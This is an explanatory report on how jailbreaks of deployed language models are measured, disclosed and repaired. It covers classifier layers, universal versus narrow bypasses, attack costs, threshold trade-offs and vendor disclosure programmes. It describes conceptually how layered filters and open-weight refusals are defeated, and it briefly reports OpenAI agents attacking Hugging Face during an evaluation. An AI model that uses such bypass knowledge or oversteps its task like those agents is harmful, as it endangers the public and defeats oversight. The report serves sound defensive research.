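# How jailbreaks of deployed AI systems are disclosed and repaired

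## Why safeguards can be bypassed and how their repair differs from a software patch

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to large language models, which are AI systems that answer written requests and increasingly carry out whole tasks, such as finding and fixing errors in a program. The knowledge that lets a model help a chemistry student or a network administrator could also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that keep a deployed model (one that customers can already use) from giving harmful help. A jailbreak, which some writers call a "bypass", is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

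Developers release models knowing that their safeguards are partial. People inside and outside the companies keep finding jailbreaks, and the developer responds by, for example, retraining a filter or restricting who can use a feature. A repair is any change to a deployed system's safeguards in response to a known jailbreak. Engineers often call it a patch, a term from ordinary software for new code that removes a fault. Repairs are only partly like software patches, and the differences account for much of the difficulty of the work.

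### The layers a request passes through

Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026: access controls, safety training of the model, classifiers, and offline monitoring. Classifiers can examine both the request and the answer, so each request can be checked up to five times.

The first concerns the account, where a developer decides who may use a model and on what terms. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. An account check can at best establish who a customer is, not what the customer intends, and even identity is hard to verify. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way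 to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The text of the request then goes to an input classifier. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Its smaller size is a weakness because a capable model can sometimes interpret material that the classifier cannot, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute also found that developers may build a classifier for one kind of misuse, such as biological weapons, and leave other kinds much less protected. Some requests also contain nothing suspicious to detect. A company's own security tester and an attacker may ask for the same scan of the same code in the same words,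 and the text does not show which of them is authorised.

If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still decline it. Refusal training teaches the model to do so, commonly using human judgements of sample answers. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report, those judgements vary and contain errors, so training alone gives no strong assurance.

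An output classifier then examines what the model has written. It can catch requests that the input classifier missed, because a disguised request may still produce an answer in plain words. But it can miss an answer that looks ordinary out of context, such as a list of flaws in a program the user does not own.

Monitoring comes last, after the exchange is over, when the developer searches stored records for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the reason for keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy that the company admits has somewhat hurt its standing with those customers. The developer can use what it finds to close accounts and to supply examples for a repair, but by then the user already has the answer.

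Developers call this arrangement defence in depth, in which a gap in one layer does no harm if another layer covers it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found such a gap while testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused the same task throughout, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the gap in the refusal training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

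Layered safeguards do not fail independently, because whatever gets a harmful request past one layer may also get it past the next. Suppose an input classifier, the model's own refusal and an output classifier each missed one harmful request in ten. If the misses were independent, only one in a thousand would pass all three, but when the same requests tend to fool every layer, more would get through. In tests reported by Help Net Security, layered protections collapsed when attackers wrote prompts to defeat each filter in turn.

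### Refusal as a learned boundary

A model learns when to refuse from examples, not from a rule written by an engineer. The developer collects requests, some to answer and some to decline, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its behaviour fits these examples. The trained model must then answer or decline every other request, and nearly all of those differ from the examples. Engineers call the line between the requests it answers and the requests it declines a decision boundary.

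A classifier computes a score *s*(*x*) for a request *x* and blocks the request when the score reaches a threshold *t*, so the boundary lies where *s*(*x*) = *t*. The developer shapes the scores through training and chooses the threshold. Lowering *t* blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin.

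Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances trains its cooking assistant to refuse dessert recipes, using thousands of requests for cakes, ice cream and puddings. The assistant learns some pattern that fits those examples, perhaps one in which sugar and baking count towards refusal. It may then refuse a recipe for glazed ham and provide one for a dessert unlike any in its training. Both errors arise because the pattern fits the training examples but not all other recipes, even though nobody wrote a wrong instruction.

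*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as a property of machine learning in general. Training approximates a boundary from data. Better data improve the approximation, but no model generalises perfectly, so the boundary stays exploitable. One might add that a low error rate on everyday traffic is poor evidence of the error rate under attack, because most customers stay close to the kinds of request the developer expected, while attackers look for the places where the boundary is wrong.

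The results of an automated test from June 2026 fit this account. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful aims and a panel of three other models to check each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. They stopped nearly all attempts that relied on a fixed disguise, and most of the successful attacks were ones that adapt over repeated tries. This is probably because a model can be trained to recognize a fixed disguise once it is known, while an adaptive attack keeps changing. Automated attacks made jailbreaks easier to find in 2026 than in 2025.

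Making a model more capable does not by itself make it harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relation (R² = 0.097, meaning differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). The effort a developer had put into building and testing its defences did seem to matter.

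### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one forbidden request or a few. For the cooking assistant, this could be a wording that gets it to give a recipe for lemon tart but fails for chocolate cake. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, such as a paragraph that produces the recipe when placed in front of any dessert request.

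The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone with a narrow jailbreak gets help with one step and has to find another jailbreak for the next, whereas a universal jailbreak lets them use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. The forbidden information extracted with the UK institute's universal jailbreaks was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

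Organizations define a "universal" jailbreak differently. CNAS uses the term for added text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, and gives the example of an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked for almost anything. Anthropic uses it for a technique that works across an entire class of harmful behaviours, so one confined to cyberattacks would qualify. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires the technique to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. A developer's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is hard to assess without knowing which definition the developer used and how many hours people spent looking.

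### How a repair differs from a software patch

A fault in ordinary software has a specific location in the code. For instance, a program may fail to check the length of an input, so an overlong input overwrites memory that it should not touch. An engineer finds where the check is missing and adds it. A second engineer can read the change, run the input that used to cause the failure, and reason from the code that no overlong input will get through. Some patches close only one route to a fault or break other functions, but someone can trace the cause in the code.

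A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer gathers examples of the attack and usually retrains a classifier or the model on them, which shifts the statistical boundary between what the system blocks and what it allows. Retraining changes a great many numerical parameters, and no reviewer can tell from reading them what the system will now do. The evidence that the repair works is a measurement of how often the attack still succeeds on a set of test prompts.

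Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example. Researchers at Amazon had reported a technique that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Both results are expected when the boundary between blocked and allowed requests moves. The 99% applies only to the reported technique, and some close variants may lie just beyond the new boundary. The extra false positives come from harmless requests that happened to lie near the attack. Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the block rate on close variants or for the extra false positives.

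Software also behaves the same way until a new version is released, while an AI model's safeguards may change without one. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. When SecureBio ran it repeatedly between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' results stayed flat, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A test result from the week of a repair can therefore go out of date without any announcement of a new model.

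Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks may exploit a fundamental capability of the model and take a long time to fix, presumably because legitimate users depend on the same capability.

Open-weight models are even harder to repair, because their developers publish the weights, the models' internal numbers, and anyone can run a copy. The UK institute points out that a developer cannot patch a weakness in a copy it does not host, and that users can cheaply remove trained refusals and turn off any accompanying classifier. Old copies of ordinary software also stay unpatched, but their owners generally want the fix, whereas the person who would have to install a repair to an open-weight model may be the attacker.

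### The dispute over full robustness

Anthropic wrote on 30 June 2026 that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It had said earlier that month that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. The company said it aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to rely on monitoring to catch the rest.

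A month later, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. It found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for under $300 each, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that another developer was already defending against. FAR.AI concluded that developers' choices, rather than the technology, now limit security.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. FAR.AI built its attacks from known components, held some attacks back, and described a good result as a minimum standard, not proof that a system is secure. Its findings cannot show how systems would withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, which are a large part of what Anthropic is talking about. Anthropic had an interest in the argument because it was contesting the withdrawal of its own model, but it had made the same point at launch, before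 any dispute arose. However, "no model is perfect" can also excuse a developer that has not blocked last year's attacks. The UK institute's evidence supports FAR.AI on this point. Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others took specialists many hours to break, and the difference usually depended on how much effort the company had made. Anyone judging a particular failure should find out early whether the technique was already known.

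### Measured robustness

The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The UK government described this more mildly as vulnerability to "some form of bypass". The same research also shows improvement. The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, while the later one took over 7 hours and required a new technique.

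However, biology is among the best defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, compared the time needed to bypass safeguards: 5 hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Expert hours also measure only how long it takes to make a model comply, not whether its answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

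The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, and later results are mixed. CNAS notes that by January 2026 Anthropic had a defensive method that yielded no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of testing. In April, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a covert US government test of four consumer chatbots that spring. Every chatbot refused at first, but investigators got past each one's safeguards in under 12 hours.

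The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, offers a more current measure. Gray Swan runs jailbreak attempts against each model and publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks its safeguards. The figures below are from the tracker as of early December 2026, for models Gray Swan assessed in November.

| Model | Chemical misuse, chance of a break per attempt | Biological misuse, chance of a break per attempt |
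|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attackers can try more than once, so even these small per-attempt rates can add up to a high chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1.4% per attempt, 50 attempts give about an even chance. At 6.2%, they give about 96%. Real attempts are not independent: some requests may never succeed, attackers learn from failure, and a developer that notices 50 attempts can close the account. The calculation shows only that the per-attempt success rate is different from a determined person's overall chance of success. iAfrica, reporting on the tracker's launch, noted that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

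Gray Swan also runs public competitions with prize money. Its November 2026 round drew 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Nearly three quarters of the participants never broke a model, so doing it takes some skill or persistence.

Gray Swan has ties to AI developers that could bias its evaluations. According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, it sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It keeps its test prompts private so that they stay out of training data, which is sensible but makes the figures hard for outsiders to check.

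## Deciding whether to release a model with partial safeguards

No developer can make a model's safeguards complete, so it has to decide before launch how much failure it can accept. In six steps, the developer names the harms it wants to prevent, estimates what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed, measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak, sets the classifier's threshold, chooses who gets access, and states at launch what weakness remains. In practice the steps overlap. For example, a developer that cannot make jailbreaks hard enough to find may restrict access instead.

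### Naming the harms

"Cyberattacks" and "dangerous biology" are too vague to train a classifier on, because much of the work in these fields is dual use, meaning that attackers and defenders both do it. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

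| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that turns a flaw into an attack), finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
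| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic admits that defenders also regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it blocks these techniques because they help attackers far more. Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and whether they have permission.

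Anthropic also lists what these classifiers do not cover, such as cheating in games and online fraud without malware. The company does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), because it publishes those instructions itself. Outside researchers can use a list like this to see which findings the company will treat as jailbreaks.

Blocking some categories of request also serves the developer's commercial interests. Fable 5 has a classifier for requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies the classifier by the risk that the model would speed up other developers who may have weaker safeguards, but the classifier also makes the model less useful to competitors. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress.

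### Estimating the uplift if safeguards fail

Uplift is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model beyond what other available tools allow. A developer can estimate it by switching off the safeguards and comparing the model with others that an attacker could already use.

Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, an older public model, and the gap between them depended heavily on the task. In one test, the models had to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of them and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. In another, the models had to build working exploits from known crashes in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A developer that ran only the first test would have concluded that Mythos 5 added little to what Opus 4.8 could already do.

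Neither result measures how likely an attack is to succeed in the real world. The Firefox test ran without the browser's process sandbox, which confines harmful code, and without several other defences. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of the model and judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security if it already had access to them. The model did not complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

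Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, but considered the results strong enough to justify adding safeguards to the public version. This method seems right to me because a tier is a coarse summary, and the Firefox result shows much more specifically what an attacker would gain.

Biological uplift was harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Because of this uncertainty, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked.

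### Whether weaker models already give the same help

Developers sometimes argue that a jailbreak matters little because weaker public models already give the same help. If that is true, blocking the request inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers. Anthropic made this argument about the technique that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

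These tests support a claim only about those vulnerabilities. To learn whether the technique could also unlock more dangerous help, someone would have to try it on tasks where the models differ greatly, such as the Firefox exploits. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but its announcement includes no results from such tasks.

A fair comparison must also include the quality of the help. If a weaker model produces ten possible exploits and only one works, the attacker needs the expertise to pick it out. A stronger model that produces a working exploit on the first try gives real uplift, even though both models can produce one.

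The comparison also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool offered. Today every scanner detects it, so a model that found it would give an attacker nothing new.

Developers can reasonably relax some safeguards as public tools improve, but only when an attacker can already get equally good help from those tools for similar effort. Public tools include other companies' models, and if every developer cites the least protected model as a reason to relax its own safeguards, they all end up at that model's level of protection.

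### What a jailbreak costs to find

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Security Leaderboard* how FAR.AI estimated this cost for four leading models in July 2026. They wrote 360 harmful requests, which they call attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical details with little legitimate use, and half had an obviously harmful purpose.

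The researchers then built 1,500 attacks out of 67 mostly public components. They combined the components at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on all 72. Attacks that succeeded on more than three quarters of the 72 met FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak.

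| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost is roughly what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI couldn't calculate this for a model with no universal jailbreaks, so it used a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. The $14,000 figure therefore depends partly on how much testing FAR.AI did, and more failed attacks would have raised it without any change in the models. The estimates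 also depend on what developers charge for access, so a price cut makes a model cheaper to break.

Random search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of the four weaker models, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every domain. Both statements can be true if the attack got answers to some biological questions, but fewer than the three quarters needed to count as universal.

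FAR.AI probably undercounted successful jailbreaks. When people checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the three automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the test measures how easily an attacker can get a detailed answer, but not how much that answer helps.

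A developer can compare such a cost with what an attacker stands to gain. Almost anyone can afford $58. A cost of $14,000 would discourage a curious individual but not a government or a successful ransomware gang.

### Why FAR.AI's standard is only a minimum

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop known or easily discovered versions of these attacks from reliably producing usable help. The standard requires only defences that developers have described publicly and that several already use, so a model that fails it lacks protection that competitors have shown to be practical.

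Passing FAR.AI's test is much weaker evidence. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which made up most of the successful attacks in the June 2026 test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It also tested only written answers in a chat, but serious cyber misuse often involves long tasks in which a model uses tools.

FAR.AI also didn't test any harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect result. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's filters blocked all of them before the model could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked only 2.8% of the technical chemistry requests, and the model itself refused the rest. Both designs withstood the attacks, but they may differ greatly in how many legitimate chemistry questions they block.

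### Setting the threshold and the safety margin

In Anthropic's four-category scheme, the safety margin (the probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose) includes much of low-risk dual use and some benign use. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

A wide margin catches more disguised attacks. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because a technique that gets a request slightly past the boundary may unlock only something in the margin, such as help finding a simple flaw. The attacker would need a stronger technique to reach the prohibited tasks.

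Stricter safeguards burden harmless users. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and that lowering the threshold for blocking requests would catch 20 more malicious requests but block 50,000 more harmless ones. Those 50,000 are only 0.5% of all requests, but the service would block 2,500 harmless requests for every additional malicious one it catches.

Let *H* be the average harm prevented by blocking one of those malicious requests, and *C* the average cost of blocking a harmless one. The change is worth making if

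20*H* > 50,000*C*, or *H* > 2,500*C*.

If each false positive costs a user $1 in lost time, blocking a malicious request has to prevent expected harm, *H*, of more than $2,500. Suppose one in 10,000 such requests would otherwise lead to an attack that costs $100 million. Then *H* is $10,000 and the lower threshold is justified. If the requests come mostly from curious teenagers who could find the same answers with a search engine, *H* may be only a few dollars, in which case lowering the threshold does more harm than good.

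Several things can shift this result:

- **Retries.** If half of the people behind the 20 requests rephrase them and succeed, *H* falls by half.
- **A fallback model.** At launch, Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of simply refusing them. If this reduces *C* to 10 cents, the break-even value of *H* falls to $250. A malicious user may also get some help from Opus 4.8, though, which reduces *H*.
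- **Who gets blocked.** If security professionals send 200,000 of the daily requests and receive nearly all the new false positives, about a quarter of their requests will fail. Some of that work would have prevented attacks.

Human reviewers could not pick out the harmless requests and let them through, because checking 50,020 extra blocks at two minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours of work a day.

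A better classifier can reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt to build one by rewriting the rules that define harmful biology requests, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company reported that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how many such requests each version missed. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a narrower safety margin.

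### Choosing who gets access

The simplest option is to release one version to everyone. This makes sense if the model would give attackers little help even without safeguards. With a more dangerous model, the developer has to set the same threshold for refusing requests from hospital security teams, students and criminals.

Anthropic instead released a guarded version, Fable 5, alongside a restricted one, Mythos 5. In April 2026 it had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's public release came less than three months later. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, so most users got essentially the full model. Approved security organisations could use Mythos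 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards, so that each group would get only the dangerous capabilities it needs.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classified as having "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, given the right tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The company limited full cyber access to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that these included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that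 the safeguards might flag other users' legitimate work.

Tiered access makes a wide safety margin easier to justify, because professionals whom the public version blocks may have another way to do their work. But a small company or independent researcher may not qualify for the less restricted version, and someone who steals an approved user's password may not need a jailbreak. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a sufficiently powerful jailbreak of the public version could also expose the capabilities that Anthropic meant to restrict.

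A developer can also delay the release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Over the following weeks, OpenAI ran more evaluations and strengthened its protections, then released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

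Delaying a release is most useful when the developer has a plan for the time. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The improved classifier arrived about two months after launch, so the estimate seems reasonable. The company blocked nearly all biology in the meantime, which let programmers and other users have the model earlier.

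Delaying a model's release does not prevent harm the model causes while it is still inside the company. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident, along with the early evidence about Astra, as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

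### Stating the remaining weakness

At launch, the developer should tell customers and governments how the safeguards might still fail. Anthropic did this fairly well when it announced Fable 5. It reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but also that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Someone who read only the first result would have been too confident in the safeguards.

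By contrast, Anthropic wrote of the later Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Like a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, this means little unless the developer defines the term and reports how much effort went into the search. A useful statement also covers partial successes, the false positive rate and the kinds of attack that nobody tested. Ideally, the developer would also commit in advance to which findings would make it restrict or withdraw the model, since that decision becomes harder once customers depend on the model.

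### Why open-weight releases are irreversible

A developer that hosts its own model can change its release decision later by adjusting a threshold, closing an account or suspending the model. It can do none of this to copies of an open-weight model that other people hold. Removing the weights from a website does not delete existing copies, and releasing a safer version does not replace them. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor requests for misuse because it does not see them.

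The built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, may add little protection. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine found in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers could bypass them 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked without changes. DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service, but the filter wouldn't protect copies of the model run elsewhere.

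Open-weight models can also be used for legitimate work that hosted models may block. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft requests for its leaderboard, and had other open-weight models rate them because proprietary models often refused. But attackers can use open-weight models just as freely. A developer considering an open-weight release should therefore base its decision on the uplift from the model without safeguards, including uplift that better tools and further training may add after release.

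## Receiving reports of jailbreaks from outside researchers

A developer that hosts its own model can change the safeguards after release, but only if it learns how they fail, and outsiders sometimes find out first. Researchers at Amazon discovered the technique that led Anthropic to repair Fable 5 in June 2026, and a company of that size probably has little trouble getting a developer to respond. A graduate student who finds something similar has to work out whom to tell, whether anyone will answer, and whether the testing broke the developer's rules.

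In an open disclosure programme, anyone may report a flaw, including one they found by accident or in their own research. The company usually offers public credit and a promise not to sue, but no money. In a bounty programme, the company pays for findings that meet its criteria, which gives skilled people a reason to spend weeks searching. It may let everyone take part or only people it has approved.

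Prize competitions also produce jailbreaks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest relaunched in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. But a contest covers only the models and tasks its organiser picks, so it is of little use to someone who has found a jailbreak in another product.

### What a working intake needs

An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak first needs to know where to report it. The *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, a guide to ordinary software flaws from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a dedicated e-mail address or web form so that reports reach the people who can fix the problem. A dedicated channel matters even more for jailbreaks, because a company's usual security team may not deal with the model's behaviour. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a manager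 at the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, write that when they reported jailbreaks to developers, they had to approach personal contacts to get attention for their findings, and most researchers have no such contacts.

The student also needs to know which findings the company wants. In September 2025, the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published joint advice on programmes for jailbreak reports. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the work as a study of how far cybersecurity methods can help with generative AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the advice is to define the scope clearly so that participants understand what counts as success. For a jailbreak, that means naming the model, the kinds of harm, how many requests the technique must unblock and how detailed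 the answers must be. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) does much of this. The company asks for universal jailbreaks that produce highly specific information about biological threats, and it gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions to test.

Both the technique and the answers in a jailbreak report can be dangerous, so the company should offer a secure way to upload the report and limit who can open it. The reporter can often black out the worst parts of an answer, because the company can run the prompts itself to see them. The UK advice also recommends making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing conversations.

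The student then needs a reply. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims for the same. An acknowledgement shows only that the report arrived, so the company should also set a date for deciding whether it accepts the finding and plans to act. Neither policy sets such a date. Anthropic promises its best efforts to finish promptly, and OpenAI promises updates when it has something noteworthy to share. Both also ask reporters to keep quiet in the meantime, which could be a very long time without a deadline.

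Testing for jailbreaks usually means asking for things that the terms of use forbid. Many organisations therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. FCDO Services, a UK government body, promises in *Vulnerability reporting* not to seek prosecution of researchers who do so. Anthropic's disclosure policy also offers a safe harbour, but it excludes adversarial testing of the company's models from its scope while inviting people to e-mail about jailbreaks, so a tester cannot tell whether the promise covers her. The promise also concerns only legal action. The company could still close her account, and might have good reason to do so if staff noticed dozens of requests about pathogens. Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks avoids this problem by giving participants free access to a separate copy of the model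 for authorised testing.

Finally, the student needs a way to contest a rejection. Developers like to report that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to classify a jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting an independent expert reassess a disputed report against a published grading rubric. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would count those decisions in its published statistics. Rubrics are becoming more public. Kumari reports in *AI jailbreak* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a first framework for grading cyber jailbreaks.

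The NCSC and AISI advise developers to review their safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting reports. Otherwise outsiders will spend their time finding problems the company could have found itself.

### How many AI vendors accept reports

Most companies that sell AI products lack some or all of these elements. Three University of Edinburgh researchers, Piao, Li and Woods, examined 264 such companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025). They chose the companies from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner, because many companies advertise AI that they barely use. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through search engines, on the company's own site and in the security contact files that some websites publish. They found 168 policies, sorted their contents into 15 elements,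 such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

Researchers found no disclosure channel at 96 of the companies they examined (36%), not even an e-mail address for security problems. Only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI risks. Among companies that develop models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws. Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to offer a safe harbour (67%, compared with 18% of other policies) and to make some commitment about response times (65%, compared with 31%).

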